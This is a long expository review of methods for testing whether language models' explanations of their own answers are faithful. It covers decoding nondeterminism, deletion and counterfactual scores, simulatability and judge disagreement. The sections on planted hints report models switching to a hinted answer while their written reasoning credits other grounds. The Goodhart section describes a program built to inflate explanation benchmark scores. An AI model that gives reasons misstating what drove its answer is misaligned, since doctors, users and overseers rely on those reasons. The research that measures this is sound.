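Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, although in theory it should always give the same one. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect a sum. For example, if a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1.

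A model's scores depend on long sums. Servers process requests from many users in batches to save time, and the software may add the numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. The last digits of a score can therefore depend on how busy the server is. This rarely matters unless two tokens are almost tied for the highest score. Then the model can choose a different token, and everything it writes afterwards may change too.

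Thinking Machines Lab rejects a common alternative explanation for ordinary use of language models, which is that answers vary because parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. It repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. A server that received an identical set of requests would also give the same answers, but a user can't control what others send.

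The lab's solution is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of the small open model Qwen3-8B but cut the amount of text the system could process by about 61.5%. Other engineers later reduced the loss to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that such slowdowns may be why people use the technique mainly for debugging and verification. An evaluator using a commercial service therefore shouldn't assume it is switched on.

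Even running a model privately, one request at a time, does not always produce stable answers. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examined prefix reuse, in which a server saves its calculations for the opening of a prompt and uses them again when another prompt starts the same way. This is likely to happen in evaluations, because every question shares a template. Repeated runs matched in every token when reuse was off, but when it was on, Qwen2.5-7B took a different course from runs that recalculated everything in 37.4% of 80 simulated office-style and other tool-using tasks. Those tasks involved about ten requests each, so a single question would diverge less often. On school mathematics, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in accuracy. An evaluator who checked only accuracy would therefore miss changes to individual reference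 answers.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often commercial models give inconsistent verdicts when grading other models' work. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini was still inconsistent on 7 of 29 questions. Repeated runs are therefore useful even with greedy decoding.

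Long reasoning makes a stable answer harder to get. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early in a chain of reasoning can grow into entirely different chains. Many reasoning models also don't accept a temperature of zero. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes that OpenAI's interface returns an error when a request sets it for the company's reasoning models. When the researchers sent their request through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, they got a normal answer, so a researcher could easily believe that the setting had taken effect. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of language skills, uses an asterisk to mark results that include models for which it could not set the temperature.

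### Rewording the question

The model's answer can also vary with the wording of the question, even with greedy decoding. If the model answers "no" to one phrasing and "yes" to another with the same meaning, it is hard to say which answer an explanation should account for.

Mayne and colleagues tested the stability of a model's answers in 2025 with a task in which Llama 3.3 70B used a person's age and education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000. They had another model, o3, write 50 versions of the question, then collected predictions for all 1,920 combinations of age and education, with the temperature set to 1 to encourage variation. The predictions were stable except in a narrow band around the decision boundary, where the prediction changes from one answer to the other.

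The test mattered because many of the model's counterfactual explanations had failed to change its answer, and an unstable boundary could have been the cause. But 91.4% of the failed counterfactuals still failed under all 50 wordings. The other 8.6% succeeded under at least one, so their verdict depended on the phrasing. The result covers one model and a task with only two features. It also suggests that evaluators should take most care with counterfactuals meant to be the smallest possible edit, because these are meant to fall at the boundary, where the model's answers are least stable.

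### The ceiling set by randomness

If a model's answers to the same question vary, nobody can predict all of them, however good its explanations are. Mayne and colleagues (2026) first recorded one answer per input. They later collected many answers from two of the models to every question used for prediction, and calculated how much this variation had limited their scores for normalized simulatability gain (NSG), the share of the possible improvement in a predictor's accuracy that explanations achieve.

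They then calculated the score of a hypothetical predictor that always gives the model's most likely answer to each question. If the model answers "no" for a patient 60% of the time, this predictor would be right 60% of the time. No other strategy could do better on average, so the predictor's NSG is the ceiling. The accuracy ceilings in the table follow from the NSG ceilings and the accuracy without explanations.

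| | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors' accuracy without explanations | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| Predictors' accuracy with explanations | 81.4% | 81.1% |
| Highest possible accuracy | 93.6% | 97.4% |
| Measured NSG | 35.6% | 34.9% |
| Highest possible NSG | 77.8% | 91.0% |

Qwen3-32B departed from its usual answer only about 6% of the time, but this lowered its highest possible NSG by 22 points. The effect is so large because the predictors were already right 71% of the time without explanations, and NSG measures improvement as a share of the remaining 29 points.

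Randomness still explains less than half of the shortfall. Qwen3-32B fell 64.4 points short of a perfect NSG, and randomness accounts for 22.2 of those points. For Gemma 3 27B, it accounts for 9 of 65.1 points. The rest must have other causes, such as explanations that leave out important factors or predictors that misread the explanations. The two models' measured scores are almost equal, but Qwen3-32B did better relative to its ceiling, reaching 46% of its highest possible score compared with 38% for Gemma 3 27B.

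Using each model's majority answer as the reference answer would raise the ceiling to 100%, because the imaginary predictor would always be right. It would also hide that some answers were close calls. Mayne and colleagues point out that a perfectly faithful explanation would mention this uncertainty, and that they never saw a model do so.

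## Testing explanations by changing the input

Once the model's "no" is on record, an evaluator can test the claim that the man's age produced it by deleting his age from the description, running the model again in a fresh session and seeing whether the answer is still "no". The evaluator can also add something, such as a colleague's opinion, and see whether the model's explanation mentions it when the answer changes. In both tests, the evaluator compares the new answer with the reference answer.

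### Deleting the words that an explanation names

The simplest score is the flip rate, the share of inputs on which an edit or deletion changes the model's answer. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's answer to input *x*, and let x_i′ be the changed version of x_i, one of *N* inputs:

Flip rate = (1/N) Σ_i 1[f(x_i′) ≠ f(x_i)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. If deleting the words that the explanations name changes the answer for 30 of 100 patients, the flip rate is 30%. Some of those flips may be due to chance, so evaluators need the background rate, which is how often the answer changes when the same input is rerun unedited.

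A flip rate misses any effect too small to change the answer. *ERASER* defines two scores that use probabilities instead. Let ŷ be the model's answer to the full input, *r* the words that the explanation names, and *x*∖*r* the input without those words:

- Comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | *x*) − p(ŷ | *x*∖*r*). A high score is good, because it means the model loses confidence in its answer when the words disappear.
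- Sufficiency = p(ŷ | *x*) − p(ŷ | *r*). A low score is good, despite the name, because it means the words alone support the answer almost as well as the full input.

Suppose the model gives "no" a probability of 0.80 for the man in his forties. The probability is 0.55 without his age and 0.75 with only his age. An explanation that names his age has a comprehensiveness of 0.25 and a sufficiency of 0.05, both fairly good. The flip rate would show no effect, because the answer is still "no" at 0.55.

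These scores are hard to interpret without a comparison. When a method ranks every word by importance, *ERASER* deletes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averages the results, then does the same with the words in random order. On pairs of short sentences, comprehensiveness was 0.081 for random order, 0.437 for LIME, and only 0.105 for the network's attention weights, which set how much each word counts in its calculations. On film reviews, LIME scored 0.187 and random order 0.058.

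When a model doesn't reveal probabilities, evaluators can count how often its answer stays the same after the input is changed. In *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021) trained a model to pick out the sentences that explained its answers. They rewarded it when the selected sentences alone led to the original answer, and penalised it when the remaining sentences also led to that answer. They also penalised it for selecting more or less than a set share of the text.

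The last penalty stops an explanation from passing simply by naming every word. Such an explanation would pass most deletion tests, because a model can't classify an empty page. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model could pass their test by redacting an entire paragraph, though the result would be useless to a reader. They did not see any model do this. Comparing each explanation with a random deletion of the same size also removes the advantage of naming every word.

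*SAE-Audit* (2026) used random passages in this way. The researchers gave language models 250 clinical-trial protocols and asked them to predict whether each trial would be completed and to quote up to five passages as evidence. For 37% of the protocols, deepseek-v4-flash gave exactly the same probability after the researchers deleted the evidence it had cited. The cited passages may have had no influence, or the rest of a long protocol may have repeated the same information. If the model gave its probabilities as round numbers, small effects would not have shown up either.

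### Necessary words and sufficient words

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for the film review "Excellent acting, superb music, and I was never bored."

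| Word named | Probability without it | Probability with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| "never" | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

"Excellent" has a better sufficiency score than "never" because it signals praise by itself, while "never" alone signals neither praise nor criticism. "Never" has the better comprehensiveness score because deleting it changes the meaning to say the reviewer was bored, while deleting "excellent" still leaves "superb" in the review.

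The two scores test different claims, so neither is mistaken. A rejected borrower who wants to know what to change needs to know which factors were necessary for the rejection. An auditor who suspects that a model rejects people because of a single characteristic needs to know whether that characteristic is enough for a rejection. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to justify their choice of score by the explanation's purpose.

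The difference also appears in newer models. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) gave models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families the profiles of invented clients, each with 18 features. The models chose one of 13 financial advisors for each client and named the three features that had most influenced the choice. The researchers then changed one feature at a time, running the model three times for each change. A feature's necessity score was the share of runs in which the advisor changed. Its sufficiency score was how often the model chose the original advisor again when the researchers kept that feature and marked the other 17 as unknown.

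In 57.6% of cases, at least one unnamed feature had a higher necessity score than the weakest of the three named ones, and in 58.1% the same was true of sufficiency. These numbers make the explanations look worse than they are. There were 15 unnamed features, and scores based on three runs are rough, so some unnamed features probably scored higher by luck. Changing the feature that a model named first changed the advisor about 73% of the time. But the necessity and sufficiency scores ranked the named features quite differently, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.35 across models.

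*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) applied both scores to the words that human annotators had marked as their reasons, and found that these words did not always score well. The results also depended on the model, as one would expect of scores that measure faithfulness rather than agreement with people.

### The first design for self-explanations

Researchers developed deletion scores for highlights computed by separate programs. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues adapted the idea to explanations a model writes of its own behaviour, using only the model's text replies. The explanations they tested were edited inputs, lists of important words, and redactions.

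In one example, Llama 2 70B was given the CV of a candidate with a bachelor's degree in biology and answered that the candidate was not a good fit for a senior software job. The researchers asked it to change at most five words of the CV so that its answer would be yes. It replaced the degree with one in computer science. In a new session, the model answered yes for the edited CV, so the explanation passed. Word lists and redactions passed if the model answered "unknown".

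The results varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation. On film reviews, Llama 2 did best with edited inputs, Mistral with word lists and Falcon 40B with redactions. Of the four tasks, Llama 2 70B's edits worked only on the film reviews, while its word lists worked only on two of the others. A good result for one kind of explanation is therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same model.

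Madsen and colleagues regard a failed test as less informative than a passed one, because a different prompt might have produced a better explanation. They tried several wordings of the prompt with Llama 2 70B and found little difference. As they partly acknowledge, a model can also pass without knowing how it reaches its own answers. If it classifies reviews roughly as people do, it can turn a positive review into a negative one by writing what any person would call a negative review.

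### A grid of ages and incomes

When edits are meant to produce a particular answer, researchers measure validity, the share of edits that produce it. With only two possible answers, this is the same as the flip rate. A valid edit can still be almost useless as an explanation. For example, a bank that tells a rejected applicant "we would have lent to you if you were a millionaire" is probably telling the truth, but the applicant learns nothing about where the cutoff is.

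Suppose a lender's model sees only an applicant's age and income. An evaluator runs it on all 25 combinations below and records the answers.

| Age | $20,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| 30 | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| 40 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 50 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 60 | no | no | no | yes | yes |

To say how large an edit is, the evaluator needs a distance. Mayne and colleagues used Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results over the *K* features:

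d(z, z′) = (1/K) Σ_k |z_k − z′_k| / range_k

In this grid, ages span 40 years and incomes span $80,000. Moving one cell in any direction covers a quarter of one range, so it is a distance of ½ × ¼ = 0.125. Opposite corners are a distance of 1 apart.

Let *z*\* be the closest point to *z* that gets the other answer. For a valid edit *z*′:

Excess distance = d(z, z′) − d(z, z\*)

Take an applicant who is 40, earns $20,000 and gets a "no". The closest "yes" is a 40-year-old who earns $60,000, two cells away at a distance of 0.25. The model might offer any of these edits as its explanation:

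| Edited applicant | Distance | Model's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60, earning $100,000 | 0.75 | yes | valid, excess distance 0.50 |
| Aged 40, earning $40,000 | 0.125 | no | invalid |
| Aged 40, earning $60,000 | 0.25 | yes | valid, excess distance 0 |

Across these edits, validity is 67%. The mean excess distance, counting only valid edits, is 0.25. A model could improve its excess distance by attempting only tiny edits, even if most of them failed, so the two numbers have to appear together.

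This model approves a loan for a 50-year-old earning $60,000 but rejects a 60-year-old with the same income. That may be a bad lending decision, but a valid explanation must still match the model's decision boundary.

### Overshooting and undershooting

In 2025, Mayne and colleagues carried out this procedure on real language models. They recorded each model's predictions for every point in three small datasets: the heart-patient and income data described earlier, and a set of 1,600 houses whose prices the models had to predict. They then asked seven models for counterfactual explanations of their predictions.

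With no instruction to keep the edits small, OpenAI's o3 reached 100% validity on all three datasets. But its edits overshot the boundary by an average of 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease, where 1 is the full span of the data. When o3 had to edit a house so that o3 itself would predict a price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available 46% of the time (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors). Someone who had never used o3 could have written the same explanation just by knowing that bigger houses cost more.

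The researchers then told the models to make the smallest edit that would change their answer and explained how they would measure the edit's size. Average validity on the income data fell from 97% to 36%. Most of o3's edits didn't change its answer, but those that did were now close to ideal, with an excess distance of 0.02 or less. Averaged over all models and datasets, the share of edits that made the smallest possible change rose from 2.9% to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

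A user who believed one of the failed explanations would be worse off than one who received an extreme edit, because the failed explanation gives a false idea of where the boundary lies, while the extreme edit is true but uninformative.

Mayne and colleagues looked for simpler causes of the failures. The models' boundaries were mostly stable under rewording, as described earlier. Difficulty with the arithmetic might explain some failures by the weaker models, but o3 picked the closest of four candidate houses in all 1,000 trials of a separate test. The choice of distance measure also made little difference. With each of four measures, Llama 3.3 70B's validity on house prices was 100% when it wasn't told to make small edits and between 12% and 15% when it was.

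The researchers favour the explanation that the models were not trying to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of reasoning, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model treated the boundary as belonging to some other system and never considered what it would answer itself. This evidence is thin, and telling the model to predict its own answers as it worked raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers suggest that models are bad at predicting their own answers because training hardly ever rewards it. OpenAI and others have since replaced all of these models, but the design still shows why even a validity of 100% should be judged together with the size of the edits.

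### Model size and flip rate

Nobody can list every possible film review, so studies of ordinary text cannot find the smallest edit that changes the model's answer. Kalyvas and colleagues measured both the flip rate and closeness, which is 1 minus the ratio of character or word changes to the length of the longer text. A closeness of 0.9 means about a tenth of the text changed.

The ten models ranged from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Each model had to reach the opposite of its own first answer rather than the opposite of the outside label. Flip rate correlated strongly with model size (0.87) and rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of size. Closeness correlated much more weakly with size (0.32), so the larger models were not succeeding simply by rewriting more of the text.

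The increase of 12 points per doubling can't be extrapolated far, because a flip rate can't exceed 100%. The roughly six doublings from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters would already add more than 70 points.

Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and the quality of its edits, which seems to contradict this. However, they required edits to be both valid and as small as possible, a standard that Kalyvas and colleagues could not apply. Changing "a wonderful film" to "a dreadful film" is a small edit that changes the model's answer, but a much milder word would probably have changed it too. Larger models may be better at finding the words that matter without being any better at changing them only as much as needed.

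### Planted hints

A free-text reason often doesn't name words to delete or propose an edit to try, so evaluators can add something to the input instead. *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) illustrates this kind of test with a question asking what 3! equals, with the options (A) 3 and (B) 6. The correct option is (B), because 3! means 3 × 2 × 1.

1. The evaluator asks the question and records the answer, say (B). This is the reference answer.
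2. The evaluator asks again in a fresh session, adding a remark that the suggested answer is (A).
3. If the model now answers (A), the evaluator concludes that the hint influenced it.
4. The evaluator checks whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

An explanation fails the test if it offers only bad arithmetic in support of (A). If the model still answers (B), the evaluator usually drops the case, because the explanation has no visible influence to report.

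Nguyen and colleagues object that such tests can detect only omissions the evaluator thought of in advance. A model's explanations might mention every planted hint and still omit that a patient's race affected its answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) instead estimates which concepts already in the question most affect the model's answers, then checks whether those are the concepts the explanations mention.

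There is also disagreement about what it shows when an explanation omits the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such an explanation may be incomplete rather than false. The researchers drew 128 samples of reasoning for each question and estimated how often at least one sample in a batch would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the small model gemma-3-4b-it came close to 90% with batches of 16, far above its rate for single samples. The other two models stayed below 50%, and larger batches made little difference for hints hidden in metadata.

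This suggests that some models could have reported the professor's influence but didn't do so every time. That is little help to a doctor, because a doctor reads only one explanation, not sixteen.

### Three ways to judge the same explanations

Deciding whether an explanation mentions the hint takes some judgment. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) planted hints that pointed to wrong answers in 498 multiple-choice questions. Twelve open models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Young judged the written reasoning in each case in three ways.

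| Method | Share judged faithful |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 decides whether the hint served as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |
| A program searches for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| The same search, after which three language models vote on the cases it missed | 82.6% |

The methods' results differ most for reasoning that mentions a hint but doesn't credit it. Typically, the model writes that the professor suggested B and that its own analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. The search program counts this as faithful because the text mentions the professor, while Sonnet counts it as unfaithful because the model presents the chemistry as its reason. For hints based on someone's opinion, the search and vote together gave a faithfulness rate of 97.3%, compared with 53.9% for Sonnet. Only the search and vote judged the reasoning faithful in 883 of those cases,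 and only Sonnet did in 2.

Young considers both readings defensible, since one measures mention of the hint and the other measures dependence on it. But the set-up favours Sonnet's reading for judging faithfulness. The model gave a different answer without the professor's suggestion, so the suggestion very probably mattered, and reasoning that attributes the answer to the chemistry alone misreports what happened. Mention may be enough for a supervisor who only needs to be warned that the input contained a hint.

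Sonnet could also be the more lenient judge. For hints hidden in a question's metadata, it sometimes accepted a vague phrase such as "the expected format" as a reference to the hint, and its rate was 9.5 points higher than that of the search and vote. Young had no human judgements to compare the methods with.

The choice of judge can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models under the search and vote but seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% by one method and 74.8% by the other. Yanda Chen and others had earlier measured 39% for the same model, using different prompts and a different judge. Young recommends using at least two judges and reporting the range.

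### Unnatural inputs

Deleting words can leave a text unlike anything the model normally receives. If the answer then changes, the cause may be that the text is strange rather than that information is missing. Tests of sufficiency are especially prone to this problem because they may keep only two or three words of a long document. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) makes the same criticism of methods that hold some features fixed and fill in the others with sampled values, which may produce combinations that never occur.

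Madsen and colleagues tried to limit the problem by putting a visible "redacted" marker in place of each missing word. They found that explanations did about equally well whether the model or a program wrote the markers, and took this as a sign that the markers do no harm, because text a model has written must be natural to it. This is not a strong argument, since both versions contain the same markers and a model can write text that it would then classify oddly.

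Replacing a value is often more natural than removing it, but the replacement affects the score. Pawar and colleagues compared the two methods on the advisor task with a pair of Claude models. Swapping the first-named feature for a very different value changed the choice of advisor 61.5% of the time, and marking it as unknown changed the choice 53.1% of the time. Features named second and third had lower scores under both methods, so the order stayed the same even though the scores differed.

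In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) used a language model to rate the strength of their edits, which they note earlier studies did not measure. They found that changes to the input generally affected answers more than changes to the tested model's written reasoning did. They suggest that scores can be compared fairly only within one type of edit.

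Some edits change the answer without removing any information. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of deleting a comma, and complain that evaluators rarely measure this sensitivity separately. An evaluator could easily do so by deleting a comma from each patient description. If that changed 6% of the answers and deleting the age changed 8%, the evaluator would have little reason to think that age mattered.

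*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how poorly the scores can reflect what they are supposed to measure. In its experiments, an added program detected whether an input was complete, had lost the words in the explanation or contained only those words, and adjusted the classifier's output accordingly. On a dataset of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness score of one method's highlights from 0.13 to 0.61, and that of randomly chosen words even more, from 0.05 to 0.65. The classifier's performance on complete reports stayed the same.

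An ordinary model that responds unusually to damaged text could raise or lower the scores just as much, though nobody suggests it would do so on purpose. The evaluator would see no sign of this in the model's normal answers.

### Other inputs that fit the same explanation

Nguyen and colleagues reply to these problems with a test that uses no blanks and no planted hints. It takes the explanation at its word. If "he is in his forties, an age at which the disease is uncommon" really accounts for the "no", then other patients who fit that description should get a "no" as well. The procedure has four steps:

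1. The model answers the original question and explains its answer.
2. The model receives the explanation and writes other inputs that could have had the same explanation.
3. The model answers each of these new inputs.
4. The evaluator compares the new answers with the original one.

In the example, the model might write descriptions of men in their forties with high blood pressure, a different type of chest pain or an abnormal ECG. If some of these descriptions get a "yes", the explanation left out something that mattered. The evaluator doesn't need a list of suspect features in advance, and every input is a complete description of the kind the model usually receives.

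For an explanation *e* of the answer to input *x*, the requirement is:

p(y | x) = Σ_x′ p(x′ | e) p(y | x′)

The left side is the model's distribution of answers to the original input. The right side is the average of its answer distributions for other inputs *x*′, weighted by how likely each input is given the explanation.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the result can depend on the choice of weights p(*x*′ | *e*). If the model's output varies among inputs that fit an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient for one population of inputs and insufficient for another. Suppose the model answers "no" to men in their forties with normal blood pressure and "yes" to those with high blood pressure. Then "he is in his forties" is a sufficient explanation of each "no" at a running club where everyone's blood pressure is normal, but not at a clinic for high blood pressure, where men of the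 same age get a "yes".

Older sufficiency tests also assume a population of inputs, but they don't state it. A test that deletes every word outside the explanation in effect assumes nearly blank texts. Nguyen and colleagues use the model itself to determine which inputs fit, so they call their measure self-consistent sufficiency.

The researchers found that explanations were generally insufficient even by this lenient standard, and that their scores were only weakly related to the model's size or accuracy. That weak relationship contrasts with the 0.87 correlation found by Kalyvas and colleagues, probably because the two studies tested different skills. One asked models to find words that would change an answer, and the other asked them to write a paragraph containing everything the answer depended on. The measure agreed with planted-hint tests where both applied.

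A sceptic could object that the model writes the inputs used to test its own explanation. A model that wrote near-copies of the original input would score well, because near-copies usually get the same answer. And a doctor who reads that the man is in his forties may imagine quite different patients from those the model writes about, so a good score wouldn't guarantee that the doctor could predict the model's answer for the next patient.

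## Testing explanations by predicting the model's answers

When a doctor reads that the model answered "no" because the patient is in his forties, a good explanation of how the model decides should help the doctor predict its answer for the next patient. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well an observer, called the predictor, can predict a model's answers, with or without an explanation. The predictor can be a person or another language model.

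A single trial has three steps:

1. The explained model answers a question, such as whether the man in his forties has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The predictor reads the question, the answer and the explanation, then guesses what the model will answer to a related question, such as one about a man of 65.
3. The evaluator asks the model the related question in a fresh session and compares its answer with the guess.

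A prediction is correct if it matches the model's answer, even when that answer is false. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader should predict that the same model will answer yes for penguins. If it does, the explanation passes the test, although penguins can't fly. The paper's instructions to predictors include another example, in which a model answers that an elephant could not easily defeat a 20-pound macaque because an elephant weighs about 1 pound. The correct prediction is that this model will also answer that the elephant would lose to a tiger.

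A factually sound explanation can still mislead people about a model's other answers. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation (about 0.02) between how plausible people judged an explanation to be and how well it predicted the model's other answers.

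### Knowing the model and knowing the world

Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease correctly in 95 of 100 patients. A cardiologist who ignores the explanations and diagnoses all 100 correctly will also have predicted 95 of the model's answers. This high score reflects the cardiologist's knowledge of heart disease, not of the model. Only the five patients the model misdiagnosed could distinguish the two, and the cardiologist fails to predict the model's answer for any of them.

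A high score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Chen and colleagues measured how often predictions were right with the explanation, which they call precision, but not how often they were right without it. GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 together answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so a well-informed predictor might have scored nearly as well without explanations.

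The researchers checked that their measure could detect bad explanations by making a model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. However, they used only questions the model had answered correctly, so the forced explanations were all arguments for false answers. These explanations misrepresented both the world and the model, and the check can't show which kind of information the predictors were relying on.

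### Thirty-two students and a balanced test

The simplest remedy is to measure the predictor's accuracy without the explanation as well, and to credit the explanation only with the improvement. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, did this with 32 students and two small neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The researchers adapted two tests that Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim had proposed:

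- **Forward simulation:** the predictor studies some of the model's answers, then predicts its answers to new inputs.
- **Counterfactual simulation:** the predictor sees one input with the model's answer, then predicts its answer to an edited version.

In the forward test, students studied 16 inputs with the model's answers and predicted its answers to a new set of inputs. They then studied the same 16 inputs again, this time with explanations, and predicted the model's answers to the new set again. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, though studying the same examples twice may also have helped.

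A baseline alone would not have been enough. The film-review network was right about 81% of the time, so a student who could tell a good review from a bad one would have started at 81%, with little room to improve. The researchers therefore balanced the test by whether the model was right. In a test with 40 reviews, the balance would look like this:

| | Model answers "positive" | Model answers "negative" |
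|---|---|---|
| **Review is positive** | 10 | 10 |
| **Review is negative** | 10 | 10 |

A student who always predicts the true label gets 20 out of 40, the same as one who always predicts "positive". To do better, a student has to know when the model will make a mistake. Edited reviews have no true label, so for the counterfactual test the researchers made sure about half the edits left the model's answer unchanged. A student who always copied the original answer would also score about 50%.

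One review read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the network classified it as positive. The edited version began "Mostly just bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment". Three of six students correctly predicted without explanations that the answer would stay positive, and five of six did with explanations. One of the explanations, from LIME, identified "funny" and "moment" as the words that counted towards "positive".

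Of the five methods tested, only LIME clearly improved students' predictions across both kinds of test, by about 11 percentage points, and only on the census data. A method that showed students a similar known example improved their predictions about edited inputs by nearly 10 points. The margins of error were about as large as these effects, so the study could easily have missed smaller ones. The students' ratings of the explanations did not indicate whether their predictions would be right.

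Balancing the test between the model's right and wrong answers requires outside labels to identify the wrong ones. These labels are used only to choose the questions, not to score the predictions. Mistakes are then far more common in the test than in ordinary use, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that a doctor would correctly predict 60% of the model's answers in a clinic. Balancing also takes more labelling when the model is accurate. If a model is right 99% of the time, finding 20 mistakes takes about 2,000 labelled inputs.

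### Explanations that give away the answer

In some studies the predictor guesses the model's answer to the same question the explanation is about. An explanation that ends with "so he is probably healthy" makes the guess easy, whatever else it contains. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a score that adjusts for this.

Their predictor guesses the model's answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone and from both together. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct guess, it counts as leaking the answer. The researchers then measure the improvement due to explanations separately for those that leak and those that don't, and average the two results:

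LAS = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose an evaluator tests 100 explanations, of which 80 leak the answer.

| | Number | Right from the question alone | Right with the explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 56 | 76 | +25 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −10 points |

Overall, the predictor improves from 68 correct guesses to 86, a gain of 18 points. The leakage-adjusted score is only 7.5, because the explanations that didn't state the answer made the predictor less accurate.

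Adjusting for leakage can turn an apparently good result into a bad one. One system explained its judgements about pairs of sentences, and a predictor given those explanations correctly predicted 93.7% of its answers. The system's leakage-adjusted score was −15.8, mainly because its non-leaking explanations were misleading. Explanations written by people scored 4.3.

One weakness of the method is that nearly all explanations leak the model's answer. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97% of the human-written explanations for the sentence pairs do, so half of their score depends on the remaining 3%. Another weakness is that the predictor was a small language model trained for the purpose. When three of the researchers took its place for 600 examples, their scores for individual explanations correlated with the predictor's at only 0.29.

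Asking the predictor about a different input avoids most of this difficulty. The predictor can see the model's original answer with or without the explanation, so repeating that answer in the explanation doesn't improve the prediction.

### The hummingbird, the pea and the dollar bill

However, predicting the model's answer to a different input can again require knowledge of the world. In an example Chen and colleagues wrote to show how to make up related questions, a model is asked whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a single pea on it. It answers no, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The related question is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. A dollar bill weighs about 1 gram, so the expected prediction is that the model will answer yes.

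The explanation doesn't mention dollar bills. If the model put a bill's weight at 3 grams, it would answer no, which is consistent with comparing weights. The predictor would be wrong, and the explanation would lose credit even though it described the model's reasoning accurately. Mayne and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that such questions mostly test whether the model and the predictor have the same factual knowledge.

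Chen and colleagues recognised the problem. They told predictors to accept any claim the model had made, however wrong, and to use their own knowledge for everything else, because finding out what the model believed about every missing fact would have taken too long. This is a sensible compromise, but it means that some wrong predictions come from differences between the predictor's knowledge and the model's beliefs rather than from flaws in the explanation.

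Mayne and colleagues reduced the problem by pairing each input with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. If two men differ only in age and cholesterol, for example, a predictor needs few facts beyond those in the first man's case to predict the model's answer for the second.

They also used real records where they could, because artificial edits can produce unnatural inputs. When they tried an earlier editing method on breast-cancer records, it produced a record of a patient in her thirties who was listed as having reached menopause at 40 or later.

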